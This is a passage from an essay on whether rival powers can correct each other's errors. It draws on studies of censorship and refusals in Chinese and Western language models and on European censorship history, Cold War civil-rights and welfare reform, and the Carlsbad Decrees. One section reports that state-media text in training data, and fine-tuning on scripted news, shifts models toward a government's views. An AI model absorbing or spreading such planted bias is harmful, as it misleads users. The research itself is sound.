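Chinese training data could explain some of this, because decades of censorship have removed many topics from the Chinese-language web. But refusal rates depended much more on where a model came from than on whether the question was in Chinese or English. The gap also narrowed for 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests the Chinese models were not simply worse. China's rules of August 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and those that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment before release. The version of ChatGLM in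 the study predates those rules and refused least often. Pan and Xu do not claim to prove that regulation caused the difference, and ChatGLM's university origins might also explain its lower rate. The rules now apply to a large industry, with 611 generative AI services registered with the regulator by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

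*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied et al., 2025) examined 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia and found refusals or selective omissions in all groups, mostly aimed at the provider's home audience. Such differences between models are useful for correcting errors as long as people can consult a foreign model, which may answer a question that a domestic one avoids.

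A government can also influence models that it does not regulate. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found text from Chinese state-coordinated media in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in a widely used open training dataset, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. They then trained Meta's Llama 2 further on news that the Chinese government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

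Commercial American models showed a similar pattern. Human judges compared GPT-3.5's answers to political questions about China in the two languages and found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to Beijing 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions about other subjects. Across 37 other countries, models also tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. None of these studies alone rules out other explanations, and the effect of state media on the training of commercial models remains an inference. If the inference is right, one AI power can introduce its own errors into a rival's models by publishing large amounts of freely available text.

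### Why models are alike and why they differ

Leading developers train their models on much of the same public web text, so the models can inherit the same gaps. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 statements about 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to make rough numerical estimates. Their errors had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 on the more robust measures, and models from the same family were not noticeably more similar to each other than to the rest. Shared training text would explain the correlation well, but so would misleading questions.

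Similar training after the initial training on web text may add to the effect. Goel and colleagues found that the link between capability and shared mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Developers also copy models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Naseh and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek R1's censorship passes to models distilled from it, according to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). Outsiders cannot always tell when models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection.

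Differences between models come from law, company policy and the people who rate answers during training. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI acknowledged a software change that had steered its Grok chatbot towards a particular political topic. Raters may bring the norms of their country or employer, but none of these studies separates the raters' influence from that of the company's rules.

If this account is right, models differ most where a government or company has chosen to make them differ, and are most alike where nobody has thought to intervene. This pattern is bad for correcting errors, because Chinese censorship doesn't show American users their own society's mistakes, and censors in both countries would leave alone a mistake that both societies make. If rival empires had trained models on their own books in 1700, the models would probably have disagreed about which king was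 legitimate but agreed that slavery was acceptable.

No benchmark of the time would have counted that agreement as an error. Researchers can measure shared factual errors because they have an answer key. For moral questions they can measure only agreement, which might mean that the models share a blind spot or have all learned something true. The studies of factual errors therefore suggest only that c is unlikely to be zero for moral errors.

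### From test answers to the use of power

Test answers are poor evidence of how an AI system would behave with real authority. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the values models reported in a questionnaire had an average correlation of only 0.32 with those they expressed in the dilemmas, and even their choices in the dilemmas had no real consequences. The tested systems may also differ from those in use. Pan and Xu tested models through developers' interfaces, which can behave differently from the finished products, and governments may use non-public systems with secret data and their own training.

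The tests also do not show how officials or executives would use the advice. A leader can ignore a forecast, ask a leading question or consult a model only to justify a decision already made. Two rulers with opposing aims could give copies of the same model opposite instructions, and if the copies obeyed, their identical values would matter little. Shared values become dangerous when people defer to the models, for instance by letting them interpret a constitution or advise on what the next generation should learn. Shared factual errors are a problem even when the models are perfectly obedient, because a ruler cannot order a model to correct an undetected mistake.

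## What European political fragmentation shows about intellectual freedom

Historians studying whether rival powers can keep disputed ideas alive for generations have mostly looked at Europe between about 1450 and 1800. Europe was then divided among hundreds of kingdoms, principalities and free cities, none of which could conquer the rest. Many of them censored harshly, but ideas that most rulers hated, such as religious toleration, survived and eventually became widely accepted.

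David Hume made the classic argument in *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* (1742), writing that small states help learning by "stopping the progress of authority as well as that of power". Marginal Revolution's *Hume on the Rise And Progress of the Arts And Sciences* (2022) reprints the passage. By authority Hume meant reputation. A ruler can silence critics by force, but a famous teacher can also silence them, because people defer to a great name. Neighbouring states that trade and read each other's books are jealous of one another, so they examine each other's celebrated authors more critically. Hume's example was the philosophy of Descartes, which captivated France until critics abroad found its weak points. In China, he thought, the authority of Confucius had spread easily through one vast empire with one language, and nobody had the courage to resist it.

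Eric Jones in *The European Miracle* (1981), Joel Mokyr in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) and Walter Scheidel in *Escape from Rome* (2019) use Europe's political division to explain why modern science and industry began there. According to *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023), Mokyr emphasises that this division created a competitive market for ideas, while Scheidel emphasises that it prevented rulers from shutting innovation down. Mokyr's argument also requires cultural unity. Scholars across Europe wrote in Latin, exchanged letters and judged one another's work, so an author who lost one audience could still reach another.

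### How banned authors kept publishing

Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant, taught philosophy at an academy in Sedan until Louis XIV closed it in 1681. He moved to Rotterdam and published an attack on a Catholic history of Calvinism. The hangman burned Bayle's book in Paris, and the French authorities, who could not reach Bayle, arrested his brother, who died in prison in 1685. That year Louis revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had protected French Protestants, and well over 100,000 of them fled illegally. Bayle responded with a defence of toleration that extended even to people whose consciences were sincerely mistaken.

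Rotterdam's tolerance also had limits. After a fellow refugee, the theologian Pierre Jurieu, denounced Bayle, the city took away his teaching post in 1693. But Bayle stayed there and published his *Historical and Critical Dictionary* in 1697. France banned it, but it still became one of the most common books in French private libraries.

Rivalry between European states gave John Locke a refuge and later made it safe for him to go home. He left England for the Dutch Republic in 1683, when the English government was rounding up suspected plotters. Two years later England asked the Dutch to hand him over. He hid in Amsterdam under a false name and wrote his *Letter Concerning Toleration* there, in Latin. The Dutch leader William of Orange then invaded England and removed the king who wanted Locke extradited. Locke had returned to England by the time a printer in Gouda published the *Letter*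 in 1689.

Sometimes an author who could not escape could still publish a book abroad. The Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633 and kept him under house arrest for the rest of his life, but a printer in Leiden published his last major work, on mechanics, in 1638.

### What censors achieved on each side of a border

Famous exiles are a biased sample, because few people remember the authors whom censors silenced completely. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) therefore examines nearly everything that European printers produced. It matches the indexes, which were lists of banned authors that Catholic authorities issued in the sixteenth century, with a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed up to 1650. Authors on the indexes wrote about 96,000 of those editions, or 13.5%.

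For each index, they counted how many editions of each author appeared in each city in the three decades before and after it. The estimated effect is

(change for banned authors) − (change for other authors)

This assumes that without the ban, both groups would have followed the same trend. The assumption could fail if censors tended to ban authors just as interest in them was peaking.

After the University of Paris issued its first index in 1544, printing of the authors it banned fell by more than two-thirds relative to other authors. But an index had much less effect outside the country or jurisdiction that issued it, regardless of distance, as one would expect from Hume's argument. According to the University of Notre Dame's history of the Inquisition, popes claimed the right to decide what everyone could read, but other authorities wanted to make their own lists. France and most of Germany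 never accepted the Roman index of 1564.

Becker and colleagues also found that cities that printed banned authors were more likely to attract famous people, and that cities where banned authors made up a larger share of printing grew faster. But these cities may have been tolerant and commercially successful for other reasons. In a later summary, Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2022) conclude that censorship may suppress dissent but also lead to the loss of creative minds.

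An idea that survives abroad may still do little for people at home. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, collected data on members of universities and academies and counted their publications in modern library catalogues, including later editions. The median number of publications per published scholar was as follows:

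| | 1400–69 | 1470–1539 | 1540–1609 | 1610–79 | 1680–1749 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 72 | 93 | 73 | 40 | 27 |
| Spain and Portugal | 32 | 47 | 33 | 15 | 6 |
| France | 20 | 83 | 87 | 61 | 62 |
| Germany and Austria | 8 | 47 | 59 | 120 | 97 |
| Great Britain and Ireland | 15 | 77 | 146 | 210 | 137 |

Some of the early figures are based on very few people, including only 15 scholars in Great Britain and Ireland before 1470. The count also favours authors whom later generations wanted to read. Even so, Italy clearly fell from the highest figure to one of the lowest, and the decline began around the time of the first indexes.

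To estimate how much of the decline was due to censorship, Blasutto and de la Croix built a model in which authors learn from the previous generation's books and printers choose between conformist and non-conformist ones. Banning some non-conformist books leaves the next generation fewer to learn from, so the non-conformist books it writes are worse and printers switch to conformist ones. In the model, censoring 18% of non-conformist books was enough to reduce the share of non-conformist authors from 52% in 1470–1550 to 29% in 1680–1750.

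They estimate that without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per Italian scholar would have been 43% higher. The increase in actual publications would be larger, since a 43% rise in the logarithm would take a scholar from 27 publications to about 111. About half of the effect came from talented people moving into safer subjects. If Italian incomes had stayed constant instead of falling by about 20%, the average would have been only 12% higher. These figures depend on the model, because nobody can observe an Italy without censorship. But they show how a fairly mild filter can have a large effect if each generation learns from what the last one was allowed to publish. An AI system that steered people away from only some dissenting arguments could have a similar effect.

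The Spanish and Portuguese figures give reason to doubt that rivals will correct one another. Dutch and English printers could publish much of what the Inquisition banned, yet Iberian scholars fell further behind for two centuries. Foreign books were hard to bring in. *Church, Censorship and Reform in the Early Modern Hapsburg Netherlands*, a book review in Reading Religion, describes two Antwerp printers who knew the Spanish market well but could not get around the tighter censorship that emerged by the late 1550s. Political division kept ideas alive in Europe as a whole but did not ensure that they reached every country.

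### Italy's many states and one Church

In 1500 Italy itself had several substantial rival states, a shared literary language and, in Venice, one of Europe's great centres of printing. On the simplest version of the thesis, it should have stayed intellectually open.

Venice's printers faced minimal censorship until 1547, according to Comino, Galasso and Graziano in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*. That year, a sudden shift in the European balance of power changed the republic's relationship with the Papal State. Venetian officials later inspected books at the customs house and burned prohibited ones. The philosopher Giordano Bruno recanted at his heresy trial in Venice, but the Venetians still sent him to Rome, where the authorities imprisoned him for eight years and burned him at the stake in 1600.

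For this to happen, the Italian states only had to cooperate with the same Church, without merging or settling their other quarrels. In the redundancy formula, the Church's influence is a common cause. Suppose each government has an 80% chance of banning a book. If they decide independently, two governments will both ban it 64% of the time, five will all ban it 33% of the time, and fifty will almost never all ban it. If there is also a 30% chance that a shared authority persuades all of them to ban it, the figures rise to 75%, 53% and 30%. Europe as a whole was safer than Italy because it had more governments and because the Reformation had divided the Church.

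### Freedom within states

Perhaps the number of states mattered less than how they governed themselves. Michel Serafinelli and Guido Tabellini matched thousands of notable Europeans born between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries with historical data on cities. They found that cities produced and attracted more creative people once they had institutions that protected economic and political freedoms, whereas clusters of creative people did not form after increases in a city's population.

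This finding does not refute the fragmentation thesis, because cities could often bargain for self-government when rulers competed for their money or loyalty. But it suggests that an additional power helps most if it has free institutions, and that some of the useful division can exist inside a single state. The Dutch Republic, where Bayle and Locke took refuge, was a federation that divided power among its provinces and towns, which often enforced bans unevenly.

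Scholars also had to be able to use their freedom to move. David de la Croix and three co-authors traced thousands of university scholars between 1000 and 1800. Better scholars moved farther and cared more about the quality of the university they joined. The economists attribute this partly to Latin, which allowed a professor to teach almost anywhere in Europe. Their data cover people who obtained university posts, so they are weaker evidence of how easily an outcast could find one.

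### Why Europe stayed divided

If Europe was divided because its people already valued freedom, division might deserve no credit for its intellectual life. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues investigated whether geography alone could explain the division. Their simulation starts in 1000 BCE and divides the world into hexagonal cells with a radius of 28 km, each an independent state. States fight over neighbouring cells, and more productive cells see more fighting. If states i and j have total productivity Yᵢ and Yⱼ, the chance that i wins is

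Yᵢ / (Yᵢ + Yⱼ) × 1 / (1 + g)

Here g represents obstacles such as mountains and extreme temperatures. On open ground (g = 0), a state with three times its rival's resources wins 75% of the time. When g = 1, it wins 37.5% of the time, its rival wins 12.5%, and the other 50% of wars change nothing.

The researchers measured political unity by squaring each state's share of the territory and adding up the results. A single state would score 1, and five equal states would score 0.2. By 1500 CE, simulated China had approached 1, while simulated Europe was still at about 0.2. China is more mountainous than Europe, but its mountains do not divide the northern plain where unification began. The two regions unified at a similar pace only when the researchers removed both the geographical obstacles and the differences in how productive the land was.

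The model therefore explains European division without relying on European ideas. But it contains no books or scholars, so it cannot show that the division helped them. It also makes Europe look more like a world of five AI powers than it was. Four states with 22% of the territory each, plus 120 tiny ones sharing the rest, would score 0.19, almost the same as five equal states, but would give a banned author 124 governments to try instead of five.

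### War, persecution and uniformity at home

Europe's divisions were also violent. Mark Koyama and Noel Johnson argue in *Persecution and Toleration* (2019) that weak rulers relied on religion for legitimacy, and so had reason to enforce conformity. In their account, religious freedom came with stronger states that could govern by general rules. Theresa Finley and Koyama found that attacks on Jews in the Holy Roman Empire during the Black Death were more intense in places ruled by bishops, archbishops or free cities than in those ruled by the emperor or secular princes. They argue that competing authorities fought over the profits from Jewish moneylending, which left Jewish communities without a reliable protector in a crisis.

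In 1555 the princes of the Holy Roman Empire agreed at Augsburg that each could choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his own territory, and that subjects who objected could leave. The agreement preserved religious variety across the Empire while letting each prince impose uniformity at home, so it resembled a set of closed spheres with a right of exit. It excluded all other faiths, including Calvinism. The peace broke down in the Thirty Years' War, which killed millions.

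Defenders of the fragmentation thesis can reply that it only requires ideas to survive somewhere, and that persecution in one place often drove them elsewhere. This is a fair reply about science, where one laboratory can preserve a discovery for everyone. It is less satisfying for moral errors, because the victims of persecution needed their own government to change.

### China and other divided regions

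Many regions were divided without following Europe's path. Southeast Asia had many small and fragile states, and Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues note that some researchers think Europe's medium-sized states were an important advantage. The medieval Islamic world is a harder case because it had many rival rulers and a shared scholarly language, Arabic, yet its governments became less tolerant of dissent. Eric Chaney attributes the decline of its science to the growing political power of religious leaders. If he is right, a common cause affected many states at once, as in Italy.

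China's Warring States period, from about 475 to 221 BCE, resembles a world with a few dominant powers more closely than Europe does. Seven major states competed for land and talent, and thinkers travelled from court to court offering advice. Confucians, Mohists, Daoists and Legalists developed competing accounts of how people should live and how rulers should govern. The period supports the thesis even though China had far fewer states than Europe.

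But the rivalry that had protected intellectual diversity for two and a half centuries also rewarded the state best able to mobilise its people for war, and the winner then tried to suppress that diversity. Shang Yang, a minister who had moved from the state of Wei to Qin, reorganised Qin around farming and war. Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BCE, and eight years later its government ordered many privately owned books burned, though historians disagree about how much was lost.

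Imperial China offers mixed evidence on whether political unity suppresses ideas. An empire could suppress challenges in many ways, including through civil service exams on the Confucian classics, which shaped what ambitious people studied. Research by Melanie Meng Xue, cited by Becker and colleagues, found that the persecution of intellectuals in eighteenth-century China had long-lasting effects on literacy. But China was a leader in technology under the Song dynasty, and its governments could not always enforce bans, which could protect ideas even under a single ruler. For example, the works of the philosopher Li Zhi continued to circulate after the Ming court banned them in 1602.

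Europe is only one case. It differed from China in religion, law, trade and much else, and historians cannot test how it would have developed with fewer states. The evidence that borders weakened censorship is much stronger than the evidence that fragmentation caused the Scientific Revolution.

### What a few AI powers would keep

A world with two to five AI powers would offer fewer possible refuges than Europe did. Small countries would still exist, but those that depended on one of these powers for defence and AI might not risk sheltering someone that power wanted back. Venice's change of policy in 1547 suggests that a shift among stronger powers can quickly affect a smaller state, even a rich one.

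Dissidents would probably also find it harder to hide. Locke could hide under a false name in a city with no cameras, and censors had to read suspicious books themselves. *The Index of Prohibited Books*, a Catholic Herald review of Robin Vose's history of the subject, calls the attempt to ban new works as they poured from the presses an uphill struggle. AI systems can read everything that people post or send through a monitored network, so a government with enough computing power would have much less trouble keeping up. It could still miss in-person conversations and devices that never connect to the network, unless it monitored those too.

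Of the conditions that supported intellectual freedom in Europe, AI could improve the shared language of scholarship. Only an educated minority could read Latin, while machine translation could let almost anyone read a foreign argument within seconds. But this helps only if governments don't block the text and the translation is faithful. A citizen who relied on a domestic AI model for both search and translation might never learn that a foreign argument existed.

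Printing was also easier to spread than frontier AI is. Publishing a banned book took a press, paper and a skilled printer, and hundreds of European towns had all three. Exiles with open-weight models could write and publish cheaply today. But if serious research came to require the largest AI systems, exiles would need permission from one of the few powers or companies that owned those systems.

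Hume's point about reputation also applies here. National jealousy might stop governments from deferring to each other's philosophers, but it would do little to protect them from errors that their own AI models had in common.

With only two powers, an exile's safety also depends on the rival tolerating the exile's ideas. Michael Servetus rejected the doctrine of the Trinity, which Catholics and Calvinists both accepted. In 1553 he escaped from prison in Vienne, where the Catholic authorities then burned him in effigy. He went to Calvinist Geneva, where the authorities burned him at the stake a few months later. Others who rejected the Trinity found toleration in Poland and Transylvania, at least for a time.

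## Whether Cold War rivalry forced reform inside each superpower

Europe's rival states kept banned ideas alive, but that could do little for people whose own government never changed. A rival can correct errors inside another power only by affecting how that power's government treats its own people. The Cold War is the closest historical test, because two powers that could not safely conquer each other spent about forty years competing over which had the better society.

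A rival can make injustice riskier for a government. The government may lose allies if the rival publicises the injustice abroad, and it may lose its own people's loyalty if they see from the rival's example that they could live differently. It may respond by ending the injustice, but it may also hide it or silence the people who report it, and both superpowers did all three.

### Civil rights as foreign policy

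After 1945 the United States wanted the support of Asian and African countries that were leaving European empires, while its southern states segregated Black people and stopped most of them from voting. In *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), the historian Mary Dudziak argues that this contradiction gave the federal government a strategic reason to support reform. By 1949 the American embassy in Moscow considered the treatment of Black Americans one of the main themes of Soviet propaganda about the United States. An embassy official complained that the Soviets had no desire to improve Black people's lives, which was probably true, but their propaganda could do damage whatever their motives.

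An earlier article, *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (Dudziak, 1988), follows the argument through a series of Justice Department briefs to the Supreme Court. In the first, for a case decided in 1948, the department opposed contracts that barred the sale of homes to non-white buyers. In the next, on segregated railway dining cars, it quoted criticism of the United States by Soviet and Polish delegates to the United Nations. In its December 1952 brief in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case on segregated public schools, the department wrote that racial discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills". It also quoted Secretary of State Dean Acheson for nearly two pages. He said that some foreign attacks were false or distorted, but that the undeniable existence of discrimination gave unfriendly governments their most effective ammunition.

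The Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in May 1954, and within an hour Voice of America, the government's foreign radio service, was broadcasting the news to Eastern Europe. These documents are good evidence of what the executive branch wanted, but not of why the judges voted as they did. Dudziak treats the Cold War as one cause of federal policy, alongside moral conviction and pressure from Black Americans, and does not claim that it determined the judges' votes.

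Foreign opinion sometimes decided a single case. In 1958 Alabama's highest court upheld a death sentence for Jimmy Wilson, a Black handyman convicted of stealing $1.95. Governor James Folsom received about a thousand letters a day, many from abroad, and a telegram from the secretary of state. He granted clemency unusually quickly to end what he called the "international hullabaloo". But Mississippi's governor denied clemency to two Black fourteen-year-olds despite protests from members of the British parliament. Virginia's governor refused it in another case partly because he did not want to appear to give in to radicals, according to the historian Eric Rise. State governors did not have to conduct foreign policy, so they had less reason than federal officials to care about damage to foreign relations.

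Concern about reputation also limited reform, because a change that looked good abroad might be enough to satisfy it. Ten years after *Brown*, only about 1% of Black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children (Gerald Rosenberg, *The Hollow Hope*, 1991). Meanwhile, the government's information agency made a film about the nine students who had needed soldiers to escort them into a school in Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957. The film presented them as American success stories, won an Academy Award and reached 97 countries.

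Skrentny (1998), in *The effect of the Cold War on African-American civil rights*, also emphasises the "world audience". But the political scientists Klinkner and Smith, in *The Unsteady March*, think that substantial racial progress has required more than an audience. They find that it has come only when three conditions held at once:

1. The country had fought a large war that it could not win without mobilising Black Americans.
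2. The nature of the enemy led American leaders to justify the war in democratic and egalitarian terms.
3. A protest movement was able to hold those leaders to their words.

This happened after the Revolution, after the Civil War, and between 1941 and 1968. The advances came in bursts of ten to fifteen years, and 60 to 75 years of stagnation or decline followed each of the first two. Klinkner and Smith call their answer "only suggestive". It rests on a pattern in American history, and three cases are too few to show which condition mattered most. If the first condition was essential, propaganda alone would not be enough, and a government that could fight with machines would have less reason to reward the people it once needed as soldiers.

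### Competing over welfare

The historian Eric Hobsbawm claimed in 1990 that Western workers owed social security and full employment to their rulers' fear of communism. Obinger and Schmitt (2011), in *Guns and Butter?*, carried out what they describe as the first statistical test of this idea. They used yearly changes in social spending, as a share of national income, in 16 West European and five communist countries from 1961 to 1989. Their model was

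ΔY = ρWy + Xβ + ε

ΔY is the change in a country's social spending, and Wy is the average change in the rival bloc. X represents other influences, such as economic growth and the number of elderly people, β is the size of their effects, and ε is the change left unexplained. If ρ were 0.4, for example, an average rise of one percentage point in the rival bloc's social spending would be associated with a rise of 0.4 points in the country's own.

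In five of the six main versions of the model, ρ was statistically significant and in the expected direction. The effect was strongest in the 1970s and weaker in the 1980s, with no sign of it in the 1960s. When the researchers looked only at the influence of communist countries on Western Europe, they found no effect over the whole period, but they did find one in the 1970s.

Some of the more detailed predictions failed. Countries near the rival bloc should have responded more, since their citizens could watch its television and compare its living conditions with their own, but they did not. Strong communist parties in Western Europe did not increase the effect either. The result held after adjusting for the oil crises, but both blocs may still have been responding to something the model leaves out. National income figures for communist countries are also unreliable.

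The data begin too late to cover the years just after the Second World War, when many Westerners remembered mass unemployment and communism seemed a credible alternative. Petersen, Mioni and Obinger (2022) argue in *The Cold War and the Welfare State in Western Europe* that governments in those years used social policy to secure mass loyalty.

Fear of revolution had also encouraged reform a generation earlier. *Reforming to Survive* (Rasmussen and Knutsen, 2022) argues that the Bolshevik Revolution of 1917 made ruling elites in other countries take the threat from their own workers more seriously. It uses archives to study Norway's response, and it compares countries by measuring the threat partly by who had representatives at the 1919 meeting of the Comintern, Moscow's international organisation of communist parties. It finds that states facing a greater threat expanded social policies more,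 and that some of the differences lasted for decades. Representation at the meeting is an imperfect measure, because a labour movement radical enough to attend may have been strong for reasons that predated the revolution. But if the result is right, reforms prompted by fear during a temporary rivalry can remain after the fear has passed.

Competition with the West may have made life better for many people in the East while strengthening the governments that denied them a vote. More welfare spending does not necessarily make a government easier to correct. Communist rulers had a particular need to buy support with benefits because they could not claim to have won a free election. After unrest in Poland in the early 1970s, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev urged the Polish government to win support by modernising its social policies. According to Obinger and Schmitt, handing out benefits also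 brought party officials into closer contact with workers and gave the state a means of social control. Soldiers, police and the secret service received privileges such as higher pensions.

### From the Thaw to Gorbachev

The first major Soviet reform after the war owed more to Stalin's death in March 1953 than to rivalry with the West. Within weeks, his successors announced a large amnesty and dropped charges against a group of doctors accused of plotting to murder Soviet leaders. In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes at a closed party meeting. News of richer rivals may have made reform more attractive, as Caplan argues, but it does not explain the timing. Stalin's successors also wanted to be safe from the kind of terror that had killed so many of their colleagues.

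This period, known as the Thaw, did open channels to the West. Tens of thousands of foreigners came to a youth festival in Moscow in 1957, and in 1958 the superpowers agreed to exchange students. Alexander Yakovlev, one of the first Soviet students to go, studied at Columbia University and later helped design Gorbachev's policy of greater openness.

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a diplomatic bargain among 35 states, gave Soviet dissidents another way to challenge their government. The states accepted Europe's existing borders, which the Soviet government badly wanted, and committed to respect human rights. Soviet newspapers printed the text. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to record violations of the agreement. Similar groups formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia, and the Charter 77 movement in Czechoslovakia also appealed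 to the agreement. The Moscow group sent its reports to Western governments and journalists, and foreign radio stations broadcast them back to Soviet listeners.

Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that these commitments helped bring down communist rule because activists could use them to put and keep human rights on the diplomatic agenda. But the police arrested Orlov in February 1977, a court later sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile, and by September 1982 so few members of the Moscow group remained free that they disbanded it. The agreement had more effect after 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West and found that disputes over human rights were an obstacle.

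Scholars disagree about why Gorbachev changed course. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), emphasise material decline. Soviet growth had slowed, military spending took a much larger share of the economy than in the United States, and the country was cut off from the international production networks that helped Western companies innovate. They point out that even many conservative officials came to accept retreat because they had no better way to pay for the rivalry.

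In *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000), Robert English traces the change to the ideas of a generation of Soviet intellectuals who, from the Thaw onwards, read foreign work, met foreigners and came to see their country as part of a wider civilisation. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) particularly credits scientists who worked across the divide. In 1986, for example, Soviet physicists helped American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site, which showed that outsiders could verify a test ban.

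The disagreement is over whether another leader facing the same decline would have acted similarly. Decline gave any Soviet leader a reason to cut military costs, but a harsher leader might have cut them while tightening discipline at home, so the material explanation is more convincing for the retreat abroad than for free speech and contested elections. The West mattered in both accounts, either as a competitor that the Soviet Union could not match or as a source of ideas and contacts. If AI kept a closed country competitive, it would relieve the material pressure, but officials who still read foreign work could change their minds.

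### The foreign enemy as a reason for repression

The administration that asked the Supreme Court to end segregation also investigated its own employees for disloyalty. In March 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of everyone entering the executive branch. That December the attorney general issued a list of supposedly subversive organisations, which private employers also used to judge people's loyalty. In 1951 Truman lowered the standard of proof from "reasonable grounds" for believing someone disloyal to "reasonable doubt" about their loyalty, and investigators reopened the cases of 565 employees they had already cleared.

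Officials also tried to keep critics of American racism from reaching the foreign audiences whose opinions gave the government a reason to reform. In 1950 the State Department invalidated the passport of the singer Paul Robeson, saying that the treatment of Black Americans was "a family affair" that he should not air abroad. It also confiscated the passport of the scholar and activist W. E. B. Du Bois. In 1951 William Patterson, who led the Civil Rights Congress, took a petition to the United Nations that accused the United States of genocide and documented 153 killings and 344 other violent crimes against Black people since 1945. Officials seized his passport when he returned. Meanwhile, the department paid for more supportive Black speakers to travel abroad. When one of them, Jay Saunders Redding, described American race relations to an audience in India, someone held up Patterson's petition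 and said Redding's account was unconvincing.

Dudziak argues that anticommunism left civil rights groups only a narrow range of acceptable demands. They could ask America to live up to its principles, but linking race to class or attacking the colonial rule of America's allies could get them labeled subversive. Segregationists also used the rivalry, claiming communists were behind the demand for integration.

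The restrictions on travel eased, but surveillance continued. In October 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved FBI wiretaps on Martin Luther King Jr., after the bureau warned that one of his advisers had secret ties to the Communist Party. FBI agents also bugged King's hotel rooms. In 1964 the bureau sent him an anonymous letter that he understood as an attempt to drive him to suicide. A form of error correction came in the mid-1970s, years after King's death, when a Senate committee under Frank Church exposed much of this campaign.

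Soviet leaders used the foreign enemy to justify far worse repression. From 1948 the press attacked "rootless cosmopolitans", many of them Jewish, for supposed loyalty to the West. Shortly before Stalin's death, the police arrested a group of doctors and accused them of working for American and British intelligence. The Thaw ended the mass terror, but the state continued to justify repression by pointing to the foreign enemy. In 1966 a Soviet court sent the writers Andrei Sinyavsky and Yuli Daniel to labour camps for seven and five years because of fiction they had published abroad. The next year the KGB, the security police, set up a directorate to fight what KGB chairman Yuri Andropov called the enemy's "ideological sabotage". The directorate's targets included religious believers, national minorities and human rights activists.

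Repression was linked to the level of hostility less clearly in the United States than in the Soviet Union. In the United States, the loyalty investigations and the civil rights briefs came in the same tense years, and Congress passed the major civil rights laws in 1964 and 1965, after the Cuban missile crisis had led both sides to seek safer relations. In the Soviet Union, repression was severe in Stalin's last years and increased again around 1980, when relations with the West collapsed and the government banished the physicist Andrei Sakharov to a closed city. Gorbachev allowed him to return in December 1986, while pursuing arms control with Washington. Competition for admiration seems to have helped reform more than fear of attack did, but great powers usually face both.

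### What reform depended on

The United States was competing for the support of newly independent countries. Many of their governments could deal with either superpower, and their citizens had strong feelings about race and colonial rule. If each country already depends on a single AI power, its opinion of the others matters much less. AI-controlled media could not create that dependence alone, but they could make persuasion easier than reform by producing propaganda in every language and adapting it to each listener. They could also weaken the advantage that Acheson recognised in a true accusation. If convincing fabrications were everywhere, a government could dismiss real film of police attacking protesters as fake.

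Information also had to cross borders in both directions. Foreign reporters carried news of lynchings out of the United States, and radio carried the Helsinki groups' reports back into the Soviet Union. Inside a closed power, AI-controlled media could remove this condition more easily than any other. Soviet engineers jammed foreign stations, but determined listeners could often still hear them. AI that filtered search, translation and private messages would let far less through.

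Finally, reform depended on organised people who could use the pressure. Foreign embarrassment would have achieved much less without the lawyers who brought *Brown*, the protesters who filled southern streets or the Soviet dissidents who recorded arrests. AI-controlled media could keep such people from finding one another or make them seem alone. A government would still need police to stop them altogether, and AI surveillance could help it find the organisers early.

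Direct experience is harder to filter. In 1947 Haiti's agriculture minister, François Georges, arrived for a conference in Biloxi, Mississippi, and learned that he could not stay in the hotel with the other guests or eat in its restaurant because of his colour. He left without attending and told an American official in Haiti that he would not want to visit the United States again soon.

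## What happened when great powers divided the world between them

Foreign criticism helped Black Americans partly because the United States was competing for countries that could still choose a side. Local reformers had much less to gain from the rivalry in countries that one superpower already controlled. The Cold War produced several spheres of influence, which are regions whose politics one power controls while its rivals refrain from interfering. After 1815, a group of great powers had gone further by agreeing to suppress dissent together.

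### Joint suppression after 1815

After Napoleon's defeat, the rulers of Russia, Austria and Prussia formed the Holy Alliance. They quarrelled about territory, but all three feared revolution. In March 1819 a student stabbed the conservative playwright August von Kotzebue to death, and Austria's foreign minister, Metternich, used the murder to win support for a crackdown. That summer he and ministers of the larger German states drafted decrees at Carlsbad, and in September the German Confederation, a league of 39 states, adopted them.

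Banned authors had survived in earlier centuries because neighbouring governments made separate decisions. The Carlsbad Decrees removed this protection by committing the German states to act together. Every state had to censor newspapers and shorter books before publication. If the Confederation's assembly shut down a newspaper, its editor could not edit another in any member state for five years. If one state dismissed a professor for dangerous opinions, no other could hire him. A commission in Mainz investigated suspected revolutionaries throughout the Confederation.

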